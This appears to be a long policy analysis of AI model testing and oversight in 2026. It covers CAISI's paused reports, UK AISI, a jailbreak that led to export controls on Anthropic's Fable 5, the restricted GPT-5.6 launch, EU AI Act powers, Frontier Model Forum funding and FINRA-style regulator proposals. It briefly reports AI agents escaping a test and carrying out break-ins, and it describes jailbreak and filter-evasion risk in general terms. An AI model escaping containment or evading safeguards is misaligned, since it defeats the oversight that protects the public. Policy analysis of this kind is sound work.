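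The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they selected. UK AISI's published results are a clear exception. The claim fits the United States better, at least for models that CAISI tests before release.

It is unclear who has final approval over an institute's report. CAISI's announcement of its agreements didn't mention publication. UK AISI presumably has to negotiate over what it can disclose about an unreleased model, since the developer could refuse to provide the next one. A developer can therefore influence what an institute publishes even without a formal right to edit it. UK AISI does publish unwelcome findings, including an account of what it changed after agents escaped one of its tests, but reporting its own mistakes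 doesn't put its access to models at risk.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

The Wall Street Journal first reported the restrictions on CAISI on 9 June 2026, in Amrith Ramkumar's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to its unnamed sources, Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the executive order of 2 June. The sources expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report.

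According to the Journal, the directive came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Officials also seem to have competed over who should do the testing. Some thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A White House spokeswoman, asked about the report, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

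The security concern is a good reason to withhold some details, such as a working jailbreak or the steps a model took to break into a network, but a weaker reason to withhold scores. UK AISI had published success rates for Mythos Preview in April, together with the weaknesses of its tests. These figures contain no instructions for an attacker, and a hospital or an electricity company can use them to judge how urgently it should improve its defences.

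Budd made a different case for publication in his 30 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the Journal's report.

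CAISI soon resumed publishing, though apparently only on Chinese models. It released assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Either the pause never covered Chinese models or the administration relaxed it within weeks.

No CAISI report on a named model appears to have followed. The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" and that members of Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped. The quoted claim is too sweeping for the whole period since June, given the July reports. The centre has also continued to publish on methods, most recently the draft on measuring uplift that NIST released on 24 November. In October its partner Scale AI announced the overall results of DualChem. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to do the analysis and make the policy decisions.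 If officials have done that analysis, they do not seem to have made it public.

The pause probably affected public knowledge of unreleased American models less than one might assume from the reaction to it. CAISI had published only a few of its evaluations, mostly of Chinese models, and had apparently not published a full account of any pre-release test since the two joint reports of 2024.

### What a bad result can do under the voluntary terms

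The Frontier Model Forum can't stop a member from releasing a model, and its published membership conditions don't give the other members a vote on releases. CAISI's announcement of its agreements mentions product improvements and research, but no power to delay or block anything. The texts of the agreements don't appear to be public, so they could include a clause on delays, but that would seem inconsistent with an arrangement the government calls voluntary.

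An institute can report a problem, recommend a fix and test the model again. Developers have often responded by repairing their safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after British and American testers found jailbreaks. There appears to be no public case of a developer postponing a release because of a UK AISI finding. The closest case is Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners, which the company did not attribute to an outside test.

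In two cases from the summer of 2026, the response went further than a repair. In one, a finding by another company's researchers led the government to shut down a released model. In the other, OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request while CAISI did more testing.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak in Fable 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to trusted partners.

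On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the directive as the first known use of US export control powers in this way.

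The dispute was about how much the technique unlocked. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the technique only led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. It tested other models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all of them, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

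Independent opinion leaned towards Anthropic. Ramkumar said in a PBS interview that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report considered the government's action an overreaction (Sy and Hudgins, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*). But the government had released little about the evidence and could have known of something that was not in the report. A published CAISI assessment could have helped to settle whether the action was justified.

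Anthropic trained a new filter to detect the technique and said the filter blocked it in over 99% of cases. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Anthropic responds that the few replies that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors for misuse, which should make 100 attempts riskier for the attacker than one.

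The new filter more often blocks ordinary users' harmless requests for help with writing and debugging code. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's own account could find the same vulnerabilities that had caused the alarm. The fix ended the dispute, but if Anthropic was right about the technique, it probably did little else for security. It mattered much more if the administration was right that the technique gave access to the model's full abilities.

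The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

An outside finding changed a product and interrupted its sale, but that finding did not come from the institutes' testing. The US government and UK AISI had both tested Fable 5's safeguards before the release. According to Anthropic, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and the company acknowledged at launch that narrower ones were likely. The case therefore provides little evidence of what happens when an institute objects to a release. It does suggest that clean results from pre-deployment testing give a developer limited protection if another part of the government becomes alarmed.

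### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the administration asked it to limit the launch. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the government intervened because the model's capability was "Mythos-like". The source also said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it.

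On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve individual customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company said it was cooperating because this was the quickest way to a broad release, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

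CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that everyone would get the model two days later, ending the limited release after 13 days. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who described the decision as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected to the term, saying "No such permission is required or granted".

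This is the best public example of a release that waited for an institute's test. But the restriction came before CAISI's additional tests, so a bad result from them can't have caused it. There is no public account of what CAISI found or whether OpenAI changed anything in response. The tests may have uncovered a problem that OpenAI fixed in a few days, or only reassured officials who were already worried.

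The White House is right that the order does not let the government withhold permission. But it is harder to believe that OpenAI had a free choice, because two weeks earlier the government had shut down a competitor's best models with an order that took effect immediately. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, officials also said the two companies were letting the government approve their early-access partners voluntarily, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

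Critics objected mainly to the lack of rules. One person quoted by CyberScoop called the administration's approach chaotic and unpredictable. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that cuts to agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation and openness to outside interests undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI risks. The framework the administration completed in August might have addressed some of these complaints, but it remains unpublished.

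### What the law requires

European law gives officials powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties because their models may pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Rijo notes that the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold.

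The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can first demand documents and information. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 of the Act allows it to evaluate the model itself. An alert from the EU's panel of independent scientists could prompt such an investigation. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to give reasons and set a deadline when it requests access.

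Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These enforcement powers were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 since then. It would probably begin with requests for information, which it does not have to announce, and the Act protects developers' confidential information, so an evaluation could be under way without public knowledge. The Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market, so it does not clearly give the AI Office access to models before release. CAISI and UK AISI often get a few weeks of such access by agreement.

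Laws in California and New York require disclosure but don't give officials a right to test models. Both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials demand to test a model? | Yes | No | No |
| Can they have it restricted or withdrawn? | Yes | No | No |
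| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | Enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 directly affects system cards. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, so a company that claimed an institute's approval it hadn't received could be breaking the law. But the company writes the summary itself, doesn't have to publish an outside evaluator's report, and may leave out information to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security.

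The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. A poor test result does not count as an incident, and under SB 53 a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents alarmed the whole industry but injured nobody, so they may have fallen outside this part of the definition.

International promises are weaker still. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines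 or common limits on risk, and it does not specify who decides when a test is appropriate. The US administration made its own voluntary pact with developers in September, but by early November it had not explained how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

### Whether voluntary testing survives a costly result

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it gives institutes earlier and deeper access to a developer's work than a law would. A company that trusts the testers can give them an unfinished model, lend them engineers and discuss weaknesses it hasn't fixed, whereas one that expects officials to use the results against it will have lawyers examine every request and will hand over the minimum.

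The record supports much of this. No law obliged OpenAI and Anthropic to give the institutes such deep access to their safeguards. According to Axios's source, OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the government acted against Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment can't explain how that cooperation began. Europe's legal powers may be strong but slow to use, since the AI Office might still be negotiating access to a model that UK AISI had finished testing before launch.

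The opposing argument is that companies cooperate only as long as acting on the results is inexpensive. Repairing a filter takes some engineers' time and makes the product better. A company that withdraws a model, or delays it while competitors release theirs, can lose customers and revenue. The Fable 5 case fits this argument fairly well, since it took a legal order to remove the model from the market. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico as reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily.

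Anthropic's refusal may have been justified if the jailbreak was as minor as the company says. But a voluntary system leaves that judgement to the company with the most to lose. A developer with a much more dangerous model could refuse in the same way and would probably also believe it had good reasons.

OpenAI accepted a restriction against its commercial interests without a formal order. This is some evidence against the claim that voluntary cooperation always fails under pressure, but it is weak because the company had just seen what the government could do to Anthropic. OpenAI also gave up little. It said officials supported its plans for a broad release soon, unless the extra testing raised concerns. The restriction lasted less than two weeks, and it is unknown whether the company would have waited six months.

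Anthropic kept cooperating after it was compelled to, though supporters of voluntary testing might have predicted that compulsion would end its cooperation. When the controls were lifted, the company promised the government more early access, staff to work alongside the testers and a substantial amount of computing power. But its circumstances were unusual. It had been negotiating to get its main product back, and Bove points out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, when open hostility from the government would have been especially damaging. A company under less pressure might have responded by sharing less.

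Anthropic wants more than voluntary arrangements. On the day of the shutdown, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A large developer can afford such a process more easily than a small one, and Anthropic would benefit if the law held its rivals to the same standard. But it also had a specific complaint about the shutdown, that the directive came without written evidence or a published standard that the model had failed. The European procedure, with its stated reasons and deadlines, would address part of that complaint.

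A legal power to stop a release could coexist with voluntary access. A law could guarantee testers a minimum, such as two weeks with a near-final model, and developers could still offer more. But they might offer less if the testers' report could block a launch. An institute could reduce this risk by sharing the results of early research only with the developer and running a separate formal test shortly before release. It would then have to decide what to do if the early research revealed a problem that the formal test was likely to miss.

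The public record is a poor guide to how often voluntary testing works. A developer that postponed a launch for a week after a call from UK AISI would have little reason to announce it, and the institute might have agreed not to. Failures also stay hidden if a developer ignores a warning and nothing goes wrong. Cases mostly become public when the parties fall out or somebody talks to a reporter, so they probably make the relationship between developers and governments look worse than it usually is.

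## Money, staff and independence

UK AISI's annual budget is about eight times CAISI's, and CAISI's is more than three times the Forum's. The Forum gets its money from the companies whose models it discusses, while governments fund the institutes and can redirect them. The institutes also rely on developers for access to unreleased models.

### Budgets and staff

| | Forum | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
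| Money per year | $3 million | About $80 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Who pays | Six member companies | British government | US government |
| New money | None announced | £120 million, announced October 2026 | $28 million requested for the 2027 fiscal year |
| Who oversees it | Representatives of the members | Ministers | Commerce Department, with growing White House involvement |

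The Frontier Model Forum's annual report lists operating revenue of $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. Almost all of its income in the year to June 2024 came from membership dues, according to its first tax filing, republished on the website Siviq. Four companies were members for most of that year and six for the next, so both totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 per company.

The Forum spent about $1 million in its first year, about a fifth of it on legal fees. It hired its executive director in October 2023 and nobody else until March 2024. The annual report doesn't include the current number of staff.

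The best annual figure for UK AISI's budget comes from an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, which reported that CAISI's $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the government's backing at £360 million, which must cover several years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October without giving a period. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May, but AISI claims more than 100 technical staff alone, so the total is probably higher.

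CAISI's $10 million was part of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement in the 2026 fiscal year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of the House of Representatives. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the centre's funding at about $15 million because the centre also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years.

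The administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14% (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). In November, a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million.

### What the money can buy

There is no good public figure for the cost of testing one frontier model. The computing can be cheap. At advertised prices, ten attempts by Opus 4.6 at UK AISI's simulated corporate network would cost about $850. Skilled staff cost much more. IFP estimates that each technical employee at CAISI would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads.

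OpenAI said that testing GPT-5 with its partners took 5,000 hours. If those were hours of staff time, they equal about two and a half years of one person's work and would cost roughly $875,000 at IFP's estimated rate. That is about 9% of CAISI's annual appropriation and 29% of the Forum's income. The Forum could pay for perhaps three such efforts a year if it did nothing else. CAISI could afford more, but it also has to build tests, study Chinese models and write guidance.

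IFP estimated how much money CAISI would need in order to do everything the administration has asked of it. A basic version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, which is close to the administration's request, and a fully equipped one $84 million. The larger budget includes $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations, more than CAISI's whole appropriation. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

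Even $84 million may be too low, because IFP assumes that evaluations can run for many years without major updates. One model had finished both of UK AISI's cyber ranges by May 2026. If other tests become outdated as quickly, the $24.6 million IFP budgets for developing evaluations and standards would not fall much after the first few years.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's members have also paid for testing research through the AI Safety Fund, which supports independent researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in October 2023 with four philanthropic backers, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum now describes it as a $12 million initiative.

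| Grant round | Recipients | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 12 | $4 million | About $330,000 |
| Second, November 2025 | 11 | More than $5.2 million | About $470,000 |

The grants have produced tests that developers and governments can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, some with original photographs and microscope images. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. The second round drew more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

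The AI Safety Fund has become less independent of the Frontier Model Forum's member companies. At first the Meridian Institute, a non-profit that specialises in running collaborations, administered it. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian the "independent administrator", although Meridian's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) said it would draw on the member companies' expertise. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over administering the fund.

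The Forum, an association of developers, now manages grants for research that may expose faults in its members' models. It describes its selection process as rigorous, but its summaries of the fund don't include whether company representatives can reject a proposal. This question will matter less as the money runs out. The two grant rounds used at least $9.2 million, and the Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to research.

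### The Forum and its members

Each voting member of the Forum appoints one director, according to the tax filing. Judging by the job titles in the annual report, four of the six directors work on policy or public affairs, and none runs a team that tests models.

The Forum's tax filing lists four of the five voting directors in the first year as independent. These were presumably the four company representatives, since the fifth was Chris Meserole, the Forum's paid executive director. Independence on the tax form depends on whether a director has financial dealings with the organisation, so a director can count as independent while working for a company whose models the Forum discusses.

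The Forum also has a conflict-of-interest policy. Every director agrees in writing each year to follow it, and some people have to disclose financial interests and family ties. These disclosures could reveal, for example, that a director's spouse owned one of the Forum's contractors. The policy does little about the conflict that all six directors share, and the filing doesn't mention a rule that directors step aside when the board discusses their own company. The Forum reported that it had no whistleblower policy, though it was then in its first year and may have adopted one since.

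If the Forum's staff found that a member was ignoring the guidance on elicitation and wanted to say so publicly, no published rule would let that company veto the statement, but none would protect the staff if the company objected. The company's representative sits on the board with five others, whose own companies could be the subject of the next report. If members pay equal fees, the company also provides a sixth of the budget. Members commit to fund the Forum for at least three years, which makes a sudden withdrawal less likely but doesn't stop a company from leaving later.

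The Frontier Model Forum's publications list includes no evaluation of a named member's model. This fits the concern about self-censorship, but it is weak evidence because the Forum has never had the job of testing models. The member companies may have avoided the problem by giving the Forum work that seldom produces bad news about any one of them.

The Frontier Model Forum sees its closeness to the companies as a strength because it can draw on their technical and operational expertise. This is a fair point about guidance, since outsiders would struggle to describe how developers run tests that they don't publish. The Forum's policy against lobbying should reassure people who worry about its influence on legislators, but it doesn't affect whether members can influence what the Forum publishes about them.

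### The institutes and their governments

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and replaced him before he had finished joining. An official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. If that is right, the objection was probably to Anthropic in particular, since an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would have applied equally to his work at OpenAI.

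Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Axios reported in July that he was resigning after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since led the centre on an acting basis.

The White House has become more involved. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, about six months earlier to help manage the centre. The three CAISI officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

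Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings might be altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Others argued that staff closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. The White House official's explanation that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor supports the second view. Both views could be right, because an office that advises the president directly may have more effect on decisions but less freedom to publish its findings. There is no public evidence that officials have changed a test result, but they ordered a pause in CAISI's public reports in June 2026, a year after the government rewrote the centre's mandate.

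UK AISI has had an easier time, though its leadership has changed too. It had an interim director in May, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, stepped back at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

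The institute has also survived a change of governing party. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, created it, and Labour governments have kept it and given it more money. This political support has given UK AISI more protection than CAISI has had, but ministers can still change its work or its leaders without passing a law because it is part of a government department.

### The institutes and the developers

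An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to be gentle with developers. The New York Times reports that developers don't tell UK AISI's researchers how they train their best models. The institute also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and parts of government. Outsiders can't tell how much of this secrecy protects the public rather than a company's reputation.

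No developer is publicly known to have cut off an institute because of a harsh finding. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to UK AISI, but the White House had asked American companies that same month to withhold new models from the British, which makes retaliation a less likely explanation. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in Anthropic's and Google's models, and both companies have continued to work with it. Its website features a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

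Developers also benefit from these tests. Xander Davies, who leads the British team that attacks safeguards, said of the companies, "They actually strengthen their system with us." A good result from a government tester is useful publicity, and a company that ended its cooperation after a bad one would look as if it had something to hide. These incentives probably protect an institute that reports a serious jailbreak. They would do less to prevent smaller concessions by the institute, such as softening a summary or delaying a report until after the launch, which readers would never notice.

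Gifts from developers could create another kind of dependence. The British government package that gave UK AISI £120 million also included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The Treasury called this a vote of confidence in the UK. The credits don't go to UK AISI, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value. But ministers who oversee the institute's testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models will also want to keep the companies' support for the lab.

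In the United States, Anthropic promised in June to provide computing power and staff for the government's testing. IFP wants Congress to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support CAISI, for example by paying for fellowships. Under that proposal, Congress would still have to fund the centre's core work. The safest version would also bar developers from paying for any test of their own models, because a centre with $15 million a year could soon depend on even a modest gift.

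### Staff who move between developers and institutes

UK AISI recruits heavily from the companies it tests. Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Others come from the security services. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

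It would be hard to staff an institute without hiring from AI developers, because relatively few people have trained a frontier model or built its safeguards, and most of them learned how at a developer. Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI's employees can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. IFP assumes almost the same average salary for CAISI's technical staff and says senior researchers would need more.

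The case against hiring from AI companies is that former employees may bring their old company's assumptions with them, go easy on friends, or want to go back. Some at UK AISI call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. A tester who hopes to work for OpenAI in two years has a reason not to embarrass it. The institute's published work shows little sign of favouritism. Its findings about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, were unflattering. But bias could also affect which risks the institute studies first, and published results can't rule that out.

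Owning shares is a more direct conflict, because a single report could raise or lower their value by a large amount. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, a choice he called "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion in May 2026. A $10,000 stake at the first valuation would have been worth about $2.25 million at the second, before dilution by later investors.

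General rules for public employees cover some of these problems. US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, and ethics rules can keep them off matters involving a former employer for a year unless the agency gives permission. In Britain, civil servants may need approval for outside jobs for up to two years after they leave. Strict rules can make it harder for a small body to use the experts it hires. If CAISI hired an expert from Google to test safeguards, the centre might have to keep that person away from Google's models for the first year, when the expert's knowledge of them would be freshest.

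## The plan for an industry standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation that would combine AI companies' money, which could pay for thorough testing of frontier models, with governments' authority to act on the results. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), a similar organisation without government oversight.

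### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets and enforces rules for its industry. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a non-profit funded by members' fees. FINRA licenses people who sell securities, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes.

Brokers must follow FINRA's rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in August 2026 that self-regulatory organisations can investigate members, rule on violations, impose fines and exclude firms from the market. Exclusion is the most serious penalty, because a firm generally has to belong to FINRA to sell securities to the public.

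The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory organisation it oversees. Firms can also appeal FINRA's decisions. For example, FINRA might fine a broker for selling risky bonds to retired customers without checking whether they could afford the losses. If the broker loses its case inside FINRA, it can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

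FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who are barred from having a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 industry governors. The public majority is thin enough that if one public governor voted with all 10 industry governors, the board would tie 11–11.

FINRA has often looked lenient despite SEC oversight. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. For example, a broker that skipped checks costing $10 million a year and paid a $15 million fine every three years would save $5 million a year. Kahn also reports that FINRA labelled no brokers "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk brokers. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises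 law firms in securities cases, so it may be inclined to find fault, but that wouldn't change the fact that FINRA labelled no brokers.

### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026, Hassabis called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI under federal oversight. Its main features would be:

- **Funding:** "Substantial" money, most of it probably from industry, would pay for skilled staff and for the computing that large-scale tests need.
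- **Board:** Members would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.
- **Scope:** The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that passed certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open. Weaker models, for instance from startups or universities, would be exempt.
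- **Tests:** These would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious risks, including attempts by AI agents to deceive people or get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests relevant to national security.
- **Timing:** Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release.
- **Compulsion:** Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass them to release a frontier model in the United States.

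In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a board with a majority of independent members, which the essay doesn't promise. He also said he hoped the body would be working by the end of the year.

The 30 days are a maximum, as in Executive Order 14409. Kahn writes that developers would submit models "at least 30 days" before release, which would be a much stronger commitment than the one in the essay.

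Hassabis expected the body to consult developers on its first tests. He acknowledged that they might tune their models to those tests, and wanted the body eventually to write tests without them and keep those private. He also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough, a role that no existing testing venue has.

The weakest part of the plan is the step from voluntary to compulsory testing. Hassabis didn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told reporters that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary testing but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Making the tests compulsory would also require a law, so testing could stay voluntary until Congress passed one.

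Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Some of these people probably liked the voluntary first phase and others the compulsory second one, so their support is little evidence of whether the second phase would ever happen.

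### Amodei's federal agency

A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for something stricter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wanted the government to regulate the models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft.

Under Amodei's plan, every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation would have to undergo outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei limited this power to the four risks and asked for safeguards against political favouritism.

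The two plans overlap, although they follow different precedents. Amodei would let private organisations do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them, and Hassabis would eventually keep models that failed the tests off the American market. The plans differ mainly in the first few years. From the day it opened, Amodei's agency could block the launch of a model that did badly on a biological test. During the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, the developer could still launch that model.

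Hassabis's plan to start with a trial period makes sense if the tests aren't yet reliable. An unreliable compulsory test would delay useful products by failing harmless models, or give false comfort by passing dangerous ones. A trial would let the testers find such faults before any launch depended on the results. Amodei answers that the dangers have already arrived. Until 2026 he had mostly supported transparency laws, partly because he feared that binding rules written too early would miss the real risks. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview helped change his mind.

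OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, gave the outside evaluator less power than either of the other two plans did. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator OpenAI proposed could not block a release.

### How the federal plan stalled

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a similar regulator, which would answer to the SEC (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop the plan.

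Thomas lists self-regulatory organisations in futures trading, electricity and horse racing that Congress has placed under government supervision. Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations is therefore too narrow. The SEC does have the most experience supervising them, but Thomas notes that it lacks the technical staff and secure facilities to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. He would build the supervisor around CAISI instead.

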